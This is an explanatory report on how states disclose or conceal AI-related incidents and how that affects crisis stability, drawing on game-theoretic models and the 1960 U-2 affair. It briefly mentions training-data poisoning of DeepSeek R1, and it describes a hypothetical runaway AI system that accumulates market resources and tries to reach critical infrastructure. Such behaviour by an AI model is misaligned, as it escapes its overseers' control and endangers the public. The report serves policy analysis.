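# Disclosure of AI-related incidents between states and its effects on crisis stability

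## AI incidents between states and the ways to disclose them

States spy on each other's work on artificial intelligence (AI), some prepare to sabotage it, and many deploy AI systems whose failures can affect rivals. An AI-related incident is any such act or failure that affects another state, or a hostile operation that uses AI as a tool. Disclosure means giving another state or the public information about an incident that it did not have or could not confirm.

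Suppose two rival states are in a tense dispute over an island. In one of them, a cluster of several thousand chips that is training a new model for the armed forces stops working overnight. Engineers find corrupted files, which could be the result of a bad software update or an intruder. Before the engineers know which, the government must decide whether to raise its alert level and whether to say anything to the other side. If it raises the alert level and says nothing, the rival, which may have had no part in the failure, will see only that its opponent's forces have begun to move.

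The same problem arose with older machines. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated an incoming American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to report an attack or a fault. He correctly reported a fault. Horowitz (2026) describes the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and notes that the system used no machine learning. An officer who trusted the machine more than his own judgement could have helped start a nuclear war.

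### Four kinds of incident

Espionage against AI developers is the theft of what they know or have built, such as research or a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It includes illicit distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another against the provider's rules. The OECD's *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Theft of U.S. AI Models* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of copying American models in this way on an industrial scale. The thief knows about the theft first, and the victim may notice late or never because it still has its own copy. A company that does notice usually knows before its own government. The thief's government may also be unaware if a private firm acted alone, and the accusation against "Chinese entities" leaves open whether that happened.

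Sabotage of AI systems, which damages them or makes them unreliable, ranges from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying a data centre. A saboteur can also tamper with training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which gave the model a hidden weakness. The perpetrator of such an act knows what happened, but the victim sees at most a symptom and, if the sabotage is done well, blames its own engineers.

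Hostile operations that use AI may target anything from a ministry to a bank or power grid. Evidence of an operation is split between the target, which sees an intrusion into its network, and the company hosting the AI model, which may see the instructions the attackers typed. Fear of such operations can arise before any attack. The OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026) records that China protested in March 2026 over reports that the US Department of Defense was exploring AI tools to scout and possibly attack Chinese critical infrastructure.

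The fourth kind of incident is an AI failure that crosses a border with no hostile intent behind it. Lawfare, a legal and security outlet, describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that the system's actions are unintended. In the second, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third state has trained an advanced AI system that is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The drone's operator would probably be the first to know in the first case. In the second, it might be the laboratory or an outsider who notices unusual trades.

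*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) explains why no one may have all the information about an incident. A developer can observe that its model has helped a user with a weapon, or that weights have left its servers, but it cannot see the harm that follows elsewhere. The state that suffers the harm can see the damage but not what led to it. The paper therefore proposes sending a few types of event, including stolen weights and loss of developer control, straight to the international level before anyone has confirmed damage.

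These four kinds of incident are hard to tell apart while one is happening. The failed cluster counts as an accident until somebody finds an intruder, and the government has to act before then. Proposals for sharing information about incidents tend to assume that the kind of incident is already known. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. It proposes that governments notify each other of malfunctions and of thefts by criminals or other non-state actors, and leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms. This division is sensible, since an accusation could wreck a channel built for warnings, but it gives less guidance when the victim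 does not yet know whether the incident was a hostile act by a state.

Another gap is that existing rules exempt military matters. Gomez and colleagues applied an eight-step test to ten incidents to determine whether each needed an international response. A case of AI-assisted, state-sponsored cyber-espionage qualified at once, but a case of military AI targeting was excluded near the start because the test follows existing rules. Yet a rival is most likely to mistake a failure for an attack when it occurs in a military system.

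### Silence, private warnings and public statements

A state that knows something about an incident can keep quiet. Silence protects how it learned of the incident and gives it time to investigate. It also leaves the rival to draw its own conclusions from what it can see, such as a sudden alert or a disconnected network.

Private disclosure goes only to the other government, through diplomats, a hotline or an intelligence channel. Both sides can then correct a mistake or settle a grievance out of public view. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up such a channel for AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports.

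A state can also disclose an incident to its allies or an international body. Allies may have evidence that it lacks, and a joint statement is harder to dismiss as one government's grudge. The British research institute Chatham House cites the united front that the United Kingdom and the European Union showed in December 2024, when they jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat. It is less hopeful about large multilateral bodies in an emergency, because they work by consensus and so move slowly. It considers them useful before an emergency, when states need to agree on common terms and on what they will not tolerate.

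Public disclosure reaches everyone, and it is not always a government's choice, since a company may publish its own findings or an official may leak information. Once information is public, nobody can take it back or limit it to the people who needed it. The order of steps therefore matters. A state can warn privately and still go public a week later, but it gives up the chance of a quiet settlement if it starts with a press conference.

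A state can use any of these routes to admit its own act or failure, or to expose someone else's.

The mildest form of admission is an incident notification, a factual message that something has gone wrong, without accusation. Even this reveals to a rival that an important system is down, and the rival may take it for a cover story, since a state that had attacked on purpose would also claim a malfunction. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, suggest that a state's claim of malfunction becomes more credible if it described the weakness that caused the incident in advance. This helps because nobody can accuse the state of inventing the flaw afterwards. But a list of weaknesses is also useful to an attacker, and it cannot include flaws that nobody has found. Horowitz instead proposes a standing forum, an Autonomous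 Incidents Agreement modeled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which states would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning.

To expose another state's act, a government needs attribution, a judgement about who carried out the operation. It can announce that judgement or keep it private. Investigators may know which computer an attack came from, and even who sat at the keyboard, without knowing whether a government gave the order. States have become better at attribution, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that powerful AI will make confident attribution impossible. If that proves right, governments will more often have to choose between making an accusation on weak evidence and making none.

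Disclosing good evidence can reveal the agents, intercepts and techniques used to obtain it, which intelligence services call "sources and methods". For example, a government might announce that a rival's minister personally ordered the theft of a model's weights. If only three people attended the meeting where the minister gave the order, the rival would have a short list of suspects. The accuser could withhold the detail to protect the source, but outsiders would then have less reason to believe the charge.

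### How a disclosure can calm a crisis or sharpen it

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other is about to. The idea comes from the study of nuclear war. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that the fear of a first strike can itself push a state to strike first. Later theorists put this logic into formal models. Acton uses the term only for nuclear weapons, while Horowitz thinks it applies more broadly. It has to apply more broadly to cover AI, since the first strike might hit a data centre.

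Much of the Cold War literature measured stability by the hardness of missile silos and missile accuracy because analysts could quantify them. Acton points out that misperception, pressure and poor communication also matter. Disclosure can affect these last three factors.

A state that fears an attack can put its forces on alert instead of attacking first. This makes them harder to destroy but may look like preparation for war. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao ordered a nuclear alert because he believed that a Soviet attack was imminent. In the hypothetical case of the failed cluster, a short private message could interrupt this sequence of fear and alert. The owner tells its rival that a computing site has failed, that it does not yet know why, and that its extra precautions are defensive. If the rival did not cause the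 failure, it now has an explanation for the alert and a reason to say that it was not responsible. It may also offer evidence, which could remove the owner's false fear.

If the rival did sabotage the cluster, it learns from the same message that the operation succeeded and that the victim has not worked out the cause. If the victim does work it out and says so publicly, its leaders face a demand for retaliation that did not exist while the matter was secret. The accused government may feel that it cannot back down in front of its own citizens. Both sides then have more to lose by restraint, even though the damage is the same.

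*Understanding Escalation*, a study by Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The two sides may disagree about where the thresholds lie, so a state can escalate inadvertently, when it acts on purpose but does not realise how the other side will take it. Accidental escalation starts from an event that nobody chose, such as a weapon malfunctioning and hitting the wrong target. When a state crosses a rival's threshold without realising it, the rival will probably assume it did so intentionally, especially in war or an intense crisis. The case for prompt notification is strongest here, because it gives the rival an innocent explanation before the rival settles on a hostile one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful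 AI* notes that states have not made clear where their thresholds lie for attacks on AI infrastructure, which makes inadvertent escalation more likely.

True information can also make a rival more afraid. Openness calms a rival only when the facts are less alarming than what it had imagined. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a nuclear first strike the previous summer. According to Acton, this contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba.

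Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse argued in 1988 that the theory of stability rests on the mistaken belief that states attack mainly because they wrongly expect to be attacked. Acton replies that its advocates never claimed this. States go to war over politics, and crisis stability concerns only the added danger that fear creates once relations are already bad. Disclosing the facts of an incident can remove that added danger, but it cannot settle the underlying political dispute.

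AI makes disclosure harder in practice. Chatham House observes that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, so a government may have to ask a firm what happened before it can tell a rival anything. Even the people who built the system may not know why it failed. Time may also be short. In Lawfare's scenario of a runaway system, the two governments have perhaps minutes to act together, but Elmgren and Koh report that the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

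## Why states reveal or conceal incidents

American and Soviet pilots fought each other during the Korean War, and both governments kept it secret. The Soviet Union sent its pilots covertly, although it had good reason to expect that the United States would detect them. The United States did, and kept the secret until it declassified a wave of intelligence documents half a century later. This account comes from Lawfare's review of *Secret Wars* (2018), in which the political scientist Austin Carson tries to explain why enemies would keep each other's secrets. Other scholars have studied why governments make disputes public or share their evidence confidentially with an international body.

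### Secrets that both sides keep

Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because they feared escalation. The outside powers were holding back much of their strength in Korea, and each wanted the war to stay limited. If Washington had announced that Soviet pilots were shooting at Americans, hawkish politicians and voters would have demanded a harder response, and Soviet leaders might then have faced the same pressure at home. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a set of scholarly reviews, adds that secrecy can also help because rivals can read a covert intervention as a sign that the intervening state means to keep its part small.

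Carson traces this pattern through the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. *Secret Wars*, a Hudson Institute review of the book, finds the cases persuasive and notes that the theory covers only limited wars. Four wars are enough to show that rivals sometimes collude by staying silent, but too few to show how often a state that discovers a rival's covert act does so.

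AI incidents only partly fit the theory. Collusion works when few people hold the evidence, and in Korea two governments held nearly all of it. But when a company discovers that a model's weights have been stolen, its employees, customers or outside security researchers may talk. Silence was also easier to interpret in Korea, because the Soviet Union could expect the Americans to know whom they were fighting. A state that has secretly sabotaged a rival's computing cluster cannot tell whether the rival is keeping quiet on purpose or has noticed nothing. If it concludes the latter, it may try something bolder.

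Secrecy can also help a state that wants its rival to back down. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which both the state making a threat and the state receiving it have domestic audiences. A public threat is more credible because the leader who made it would look weak if he did not carry it out, but it is harder to obey because the target's citizens would see their government give in. A private threat is less credible but easier to obey. In the model, these two effects can offset each other, so that a private threat of limited credibility is as compelling as a fully credible public one. Kurizaki illustrates this with the Alaska Boundary Dispute, which concerned the border between Alaska and Canada.

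A state that catches its rival copying a model's weights can privately demand that the rival stop and threaten sanctions if it does not. The rival can then end the operation without admitting to it.

### What a leader gains by going public

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) makes the classic argument for publicity. It models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down after a public commitment incurs an audience cost, a political penalty that grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who cares little about the issue therefore does best to back down early, while the penalty is small. Staying in shows that a leader cares a great deal, which lets the other side decide whether the issue is worth a war. Fearon concluded that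 democracies, whose leaders answer to stronger audiences, can signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

The same mechanism can cause a war, because a public threat may give a leader a reason to fight that he did not have before the crisis. If both leaders commit themselves publicly before either has learned how determined the other is, backing down becomes too damaging for both. A government that wants only an explanation for a failed data centre takes this risk if it begins with a public ultimatum.

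Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to be held to, warning instead of unspecified "grave consequences" and leaving themselves a way out. Citizens cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader had kept his word, and the paper found no case in which a public that opposed a fight punished its leader for not starting one. The authoritarian governments that received democratic threats did not understand them in the way audience cost theory requires.

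These findings weaken the case for publicity more than the case for secrecy. Snyder and Borghard also found that citizens care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat, and that audience costs appeared in the few cases where the public was already hawkish. A government that reveals an unanswered attack on its AI laboratories may therefore face demands for revenge even if it has promised nothing. Carson thinks governments keep secrets to avoid this pressure. American presidents seem to have been wary of it too. In *Going Private*, Baum examined American behaviour in international crises between 1946 and 1994 and found that presidents were less likely to speak publicly about a potential adversary when the national interests at stake were modest, unless they were quite confident of winning a fight.

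Public statements may also be worse at conveying information than Fearon's model implies. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) used statistical learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. The study built a weekly record of what the Soviet Union and East Germany said in public, what they said privately, and how determined the White House thought the Soviets were. Actions such as military moves changed the White House's view most. Private statements changed it more than public ones, contrary to the standard theory that private statements should have the least influence because states risk little by making them.

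Public statements may influence a rival less than private ones because they are noisier. An American agency that collected foreign broadcasts and press releases recorded over 10,700 Soviet items about Berlin alone. Public statements address citizens, allies and enemies together, so they often seem to contradict each other, while a private message can be written for one reader. The evidence comes from one crisis and one side's archives, and both kinds of statement had little effect compared with actions. A state that privately describes an AI failure as an accident while moving its bombers forward should expect its rival to give more weight to the bomber movements.

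Actions can also mislead. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put American forces worldwide on high alert to show its resolve to Moscow. Soviet leaders were puzzled, and many decided the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Katagiri and Min credit private communication with ending the standoff.

Private statements can be credible even when making them requires no sacrifice. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) modeled a threatened state that can do more than fight or yield. In practice, such a state may build arms, seek new allies or strike first. He showed that when a threatened state has such options, even statements that require no sacrifice can change what an adversary believes about a state's intentions. Reputation is another reason to believe private statements. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024)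 cites Anne Sartori's argument that diplomats' threats are credible because states need to keep a reputation for bargaining honestly. A state that lies will have trouble being believed when it later tells the truth.

### Sharing evidence in confidence

A state may want others to act on what it knows without revealing how it found out. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), and they name its two parts incrimination benefits and adaptation costs. Incrimination benefits arise because evidence of a broken rule can bring punishment of the offender or clear an innocent party. Adaptation costs arise when the offender, or somebody else whom the state is watching, changes its behaviour after learning how the evidence was gathered. A state faces the dilemma only when it expects both, because it would stay silent if it had nothing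 to gain and disclose if it had nothing to lose.

During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs. According to Carnegie and Carson, Serbian leaders learned from them that someone had spotted the mass graves, and they returned to the sites to remove and scatter the evidence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries stop the programme, but withheld the information.

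An accusation is less credible when the accuser leaves out the sensitive details. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of secretly testing nuclear weapons but published no evidence, and Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the charge as a "crude provocation". When the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers, it was more open and released surveillance video that seemed to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine. Even some allies questioned it, as Carnegie and Carson noted in Good Authority, a political science publication. Details make an accusation easier to check, but people can still disagree about what a video shows.

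States can share intelligence without making it public by giving it to an international organisation that can keep secrets. The organisation checks the intelligence and publishes only its conclusion. After the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, the United States gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict top leaders, including Slobodan Milošević.

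The best statistical evidence concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) analyses data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and every known case of nuclear proliferation. When the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell, although other changes in the same years could account for part of the fall.

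The result does not transfer easily to AI. The IAEA has inspectors and a treaty that defines violations, so a tip about a hidden site leads to a definite next step. No organisation has a comparable mandate to inspect data centres. A channel between two rivals is weaker still, because the state that receives the evidence may be the one it incriminates. Confidential sharing also gives power to the states with the best intelligence services. Carnegie and Carson warn that these states can choose which secrets to share, and so which countries come under scrutiny.

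### The Blame Game

A victim that knows or suspects who attacked it must still decide whether to say so publicly. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this decision as a two-player game.

The attacker moves first. If it attacks, it gains G and the victim loses L. The victim then chooses whether to blame the attacker. The effect of blame depends on whether the attacker is vulnerable, meaning that the victim can hit back or that exposure would hurt the attacker diplomatically. If a vulnerable attacker is blamed, it loses l and the victim gains g. Blaming an invulnerable attacker does it no harm, and the victim suffers for making a charge it cannot back up. The victim loses c if it knew the attacker was invulnerable, and a larger amount, C, if it was guessing.

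A victim that stays silent also incurs a penalty. The penalty is n if the victim does not know whether the attacker is vulnerable, and a larger amount, N, if it does, because citizens are less forgiving of a government that knows and does nothing.

A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if silence would cost more than the accusation, that is, if N is greater than c. A victim that is unsure has to rely on its estimate, v, of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable. If it blames, it can expect v × g − (1 − v) × C. If it stays silent, it gets −n. Blame is the better choice when v exceeds the threshold

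v* = (C − n) / (g + C).

The original loss, L, does not affect the threshold because the victim has suffered it either way. Public anger matters much more because it raises the cost of silence, n. If C is 50, g is 30 and n is 10, the threshold is 40/80, or 50%. If a newspaper then reports the attack and n rises to 30, the threshold falls to 20/80, or 25%. A government that is 40% sure that blame would hurt the attacker should therefore keep quiet before the report and speak after it, even though it has learned nothing new about the attacker.

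The attacker anticipates all this. An invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable attacker facing a confident victim attacks only if its gain, G, exceeds the loss it would suffer from being blamed, l. If the victim is not confident, a vulnerable attacker holds back only when it thinks the chance that the victim is knowledgeable is above G/l. The game can therefore end in peace, in an attack that the victim tolerates, or in an attack followed by blame. Peace requires a vulnerable attacker, so knowing who carried out an attack is not enough for deterrence.

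Edwards and colleagues apply the game to a dispute in which Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat and China halted exports of the rare earths that Japanese electronics firms needed. In their reading, Japan did not accuse China directly because it had no way to hurt China, and an accusation without a punishment would have made it look weak. They interpret the American response to the 2016 hack and leak of Democratic National Committee documents in the same way. Growing public pressure made it harder to stay silent, so the United States blamed Russia even though President Obama doubted that shaming would have much effect there.

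These explanations are easy to fit because they come after the event. Anyone can explain a victim's silence by saying that the attacker was invulnerable and that silence did little harm. Predicting a government's choice would require estimating the harm beforehand, and Edwards and colleagues admit that this is hard. The model is more useful as a list of questions for a victim to consider before it speaks.

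Edwards and colleagues also identify a danger that matters for AI accidents. If a state suffers an accident or a third-party attack and believes its rival is to blame, it will accuse the rival under the same rule as before. The rival, now a victim itself, may decide to attack. The risk is greater when one side is much worse at attribution. A state that cannot work out who is attacking it, and doubts that it could hurt the attacker, may expect regular attacks and strike first because it has little to lose. They conclude that peace could be more stable if both sides became better at attribution.

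### When better detection fails to deter

The Blame Game has only one possible culprit. A state whose AI model has started to give strange answers may have several suspects, and it may not have been attacked at all. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this situation. The defender can make three kinds of mistake: seeing an attack where there was none (a false alarm), missing a real attack (a detection failure) or blaming the wrong party (misidentification).

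The first attribution of an intrusion can be wrong. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in military networks while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. It first attributed the intrusion to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate an attack.

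In the model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike, and it knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, including the systems hit, the servers used and the style of the code. It combines this signal with what it expects of each suspect to estimate the probability that a given suspect is guilty. Retaliating gives the defender a benefit of y, which is less than 1, if the target is guilty, and a loss (y − 1) if the target is innocent. The defender should therefore retaliate when the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − y. If y is one quarter, for example, it needs to be more than 75% sure.

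An attacker weighs its gain only against the added risk of retaliation that attacking creates. If the defender often retaliates after false alarms, a state may be punished even when it does not attack, so it has less reason to refrain. Reducing false alarms therefore always strengthens deterrence in the model.

If one suspect becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then attack more because they have less fear of punishment. Baliga and colleagues cite the Russian cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was a plausible culprit because of its earlier hacks. The model predicts that states with a reputation for aggression, and states whose attacks are easy to recognise, will be the most attractive to impersonate.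 A government that publicly blames the same rival after every AI theft may encourage other thieves to imitate that rival.

A defender can lose by detecting more attacks, as an example from Baliga and colleagues shows. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Before detection improves, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. Iran can be about 76% sure that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli, and certain that one that looks Saudi is Saudi, so it retaliates in both cases. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

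Then Iran improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the third it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks. An attack that looks Saudi no longer proves Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating for it. Saudi Arabia notices and attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt also drops below 75% and it stops retaliating altogether. Both countries end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

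A monitoring system that flags more cases of suspicious access to model weights, without indicating who was behind them, could weaken deterrence. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can identify the newly discovered attackers at least as well as those it was already catching.

Better evidence about who carried out an attack can make attacks more likely, even when there is only one suspect. Suppose American investigators learn that only North Korean hackers use a certain snippet of code. Finding it after an attack tells them who was responsible, but if they don't find it, they start to doubt evidence that used to be good enough, since a real North Korean attack might well have contained the snippet. In a numerical version of this example, investigators find the snippet in only a quarter of attacks. The United States retaliates less often after attacks without it, and the chance that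 North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%.

Both examples assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. If they did not, better evidence could only help the defender. A state therefore has a reason to hide its methods beyond the one Carnegie and Carson give. An accuser who publishes the snippet of code teaches the attacker to remove it and reveals that an operation without it is now safer. Baliga and colleagues consider total ignorance among attackers unrealistic, but how much attackers know depends partly on what the defender publishes.

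In the model, a defender does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, but the best policy does not call for harsher retaliation after every incident. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, it may be better to retaliate less. A new and weaker means of punishment can also undermine deterrence in the model, because a defender in doubt will be tempted to use it in place of a stronger one. Public blame is about the weakest punishment available, so attackers have less to fear if a government gets into the habit of issuing a statement where it would once have imposed sanctions.

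### Accident notices and the decision to strike first

Retaliation follows an attack. In a crisis a state may also have to decide whether to strike before it knows that an attack has begun. Assume that striking first costs it F, that being struck first costs it S, and that waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. Let p be its belief that it is under attack. Striking costs F for certain, while waiting has an expected cost of p × S. The state strikes when p × S is greater than F, which means when

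p > F/S.

If F is 60 and S is 100, the threshold is 0.6, so the state will strike if it is more than 60% sure that it is under attack. Crisis stability depends on both numbers. Backup data centres and well-protected forces reduce the damage from being struck first. If they bring S down to 80, the threshold rises to 75%. An effective first strike that does the attacker little harm lowers the threshold. With F at 15, a 20% suspicion is enough to start a war.

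A message can change p, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. One state's AI system has apparently knocked out a rival's satellite network. The rival's experience suggests that 20% of such outages are attacks and the rest are accidents. States whose systems cause an accident send a notice saying so 90% of the time. States that attack send a false accident notice 30% of the time.

Out of 1,000 outages, 800 are accidents and 200 are attacks.

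| | Notice sent | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Attacks | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All outages | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Share that are attacks | about 8% | about 64% | 20% |

A rival that receives a notice lowers its estimate of the probability of an attack from 20% to about 8%, because only 60 of the 780 notices are false. If it receives no notice, it raises its estimate to about 64%, because 140 of the 220 cases without a notice are attacks. This is above the 60% threshold, so the rival strikes.

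The notice reassures the rival because honest states send it more often than attackers do. If attackers sent notices after 90% of attacks, as honest states do after accidents, the notice would be worthless, because the rival would still put the chance of an attack at 20% whether it received one or not. The need for a reputation for honesty, which Sartori describes, may stop attackers from going that far. Nobody will believe a state about a real accident if it has hidden attacks behind false notices, and cover stories do collapse, as the American one did in the U-2 affair of 1960.

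Silence is more incriminating when states usually send notices after accidents. Suppose they send them after only 30% of accidents and 10% of attacks. A notice is still three times as likely after an accident as after an attack, so it lowers the believed probability of an attack to about 8%, as before. But silence now raises that probability only to about 24%, because most states that cause accidents also say nothing.

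The habit of sending notices makes it harder for an attacker to hide by saying nothing, but it can also lead a rival to strike after an accident. If nobody ever sent notices, the rival in this example would remain 20% suspicious after every outage and would never strike. With the habit in place, it strikes after every silence, and 80 of those 220 silences follow accidents. The operator may not have noticed that its system had failed, or the message may have arrived late. A government may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the incident. Slantchev, in *Feigning Weakness*, showed that a strong state may deliberately avoid a costly signal during bargaining, so the absence of a signal does not prove weakness. Silence after an outage is similarly weak proof of guilt, since in the example it leaves a 36% chance that the state is innocent.

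In a severe crisis, if the rival begins 70% sure that an outage is an attack, it will strike unless something changes its mind. With the original rates, a notice lowers its belief to about 44%, so it waits. Notices therefore help most when fear is already high, while in calmer times the main danger is a missing notice.

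## The U-2 affair of 1960

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for most fighters and missiles to reach. Fifteen days later the leaders of the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris to discuss Berlin and disarmament. The summit collapsed on its first day. Soviet leaders had known about the flights for almost four years, so the affair offers a rare chance to separate the harm done by the flights from the harm done by what governments said about them.

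### Four years of flights that both governments knew about

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sent the first U-2 over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Soviet air defence tracked it and told Nikita Khrushchev, who still went to the American embassy's Independence Day reception and joked with the guests, as his son Sergei recounts in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* (2026). Six days later the Soviet government sent a protest note, available in a translation released by the CIA (1956). The government had mistaken the planes for twin-engine bombers, but it gave their routes and times, including the hour and 32 minutes that one of them spent in Soviet airspace. It blamed "certain circles" in the United States rather than President Eisenhower.

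This first protest was public. The Soviet ambassador described it to reporters as he left the State Department, and an American Air Force spokesman replied that no Air Force planes had flown over Soviet territory, according to *Soviet Protest Rejected* (Press, 1956), a New Zealand newspaper report. The denial may have been literally true, since the planes belonged to the CIA. Moscow also complained in a letter to the president of the UN Security Council (UN, 1956).

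The Soviet Union made another protest through diplomats in March 1958. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the exchange records that the protest alarmed Eisenhower. His military advisers had told him to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be heading for the United States, and he thought that Soviet leaders might react to an overflight in the same way and start a nuclear war by mistake. He wanted the flights to stop, but the official American reply said that the government could not determine whether any of its military aircraft had been in the area. When Moscow objected, Washington repeated the denial.

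According to *U2 Chapter 4*, part of a history of the programme, the next U-2 flight over the Soviet Union came in July 1959, more than sixteen months after the previous one. The private protest therefore seems to have worked for a while, even though the United States admitted nothing. Khrushchev, however, concluded that protesting did not work, and later told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that he had stopped because Washington had blandly denied everything.

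Silence also benefited Khrushchev. A public complaint would have shown that Soviet forces could not stop the flights, and Sergei Khrushchev recalls that his father hated the thought of Americans laughing at his impotence. In 1955 Khrushchev had rejected Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection because he feared that the West might attack if it saw how weak the Soviet Union was. Washington got its photographs without having to defend the flights or embarrass the allies that lent it airfields. This resembles the shared secrecy that Carson describes, though Khrushchev seems to have feared humiliation more than escalation.

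The silence may also have misled Eisenhower. Khrushchev did not mention the flights when he visited Camp David in 1959, and his son suggests that Eisenhower may have taken this as acceptance. On 9 April 1960 a U-2 photographed a Soviet nuclear test site and escaped. Soviet leaders discussed whether to warn Washington, decided that diplomatic notes achieved nothing, and told their air defence commanders to let no other intruder go unpunished. On 25 April Eisenhower's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, cleared one more operation after checking with the president. Eisenhower later admitted to his advisers that earlier successes might have made them careless.

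### From the shoot-down to Paris

Early on 1 May the CIA pilot Francis Gary Powers took off from Peshawar in Pakistan for Bodø in Norway. A missile exploded close behind his plane near Sverdlovsk, about 1,200 miles inside the Soviet Union. Powers parachuted out, and Soviet officers arrested him. In the confusion, Soviet forces also killed one of their own fighter pilots with missiles. That day Khrushchev told his son that he would hide Powers's capture until the Americans had committed themselves to a story.

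Officials quickly drew up a cover plan on 2 May without knowing that Powers was alive, as the Eisenhower Library's *U-2 Spy Plane Incident* notes. On 3 May NASA, the civilian space agency, announced that a plane on a weather mission had gone missing near Lake Van in Turkey.

On 5 May Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that his forces had shot down an American plane, but he did not mention the pilot. He asked whether Eisenhower had sent the plane or the American military had acted without him, and he said that his government did not regard the flight as a prelude to war. His speeches appear in the CIA's *Soviet Version of the U-2 Incident* (1960), a translation of a Soviet book about the affair.

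Eisenhower discussed the speech with a few senior officials for about ten minutes, and they decided to keep to the weather story. That evening, at a reception in Moscow, Soviet deputy foreign minister Jacob Malik let slip that the pilot was still being questioned. Thompson's telegram reporting this, marked "most urgent", reached Washington at 1:34 p.m. the same day. The U.S. Department of State's published diplomatic record, *Vol. X, Part 1, FRUS, 1958-60*, shows that the warning came after officials had decided what to say and did not change their decision. On 6 May, according to *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*, the State Department went further and denied that American planes had ever deliberately violated Soviet airspace.

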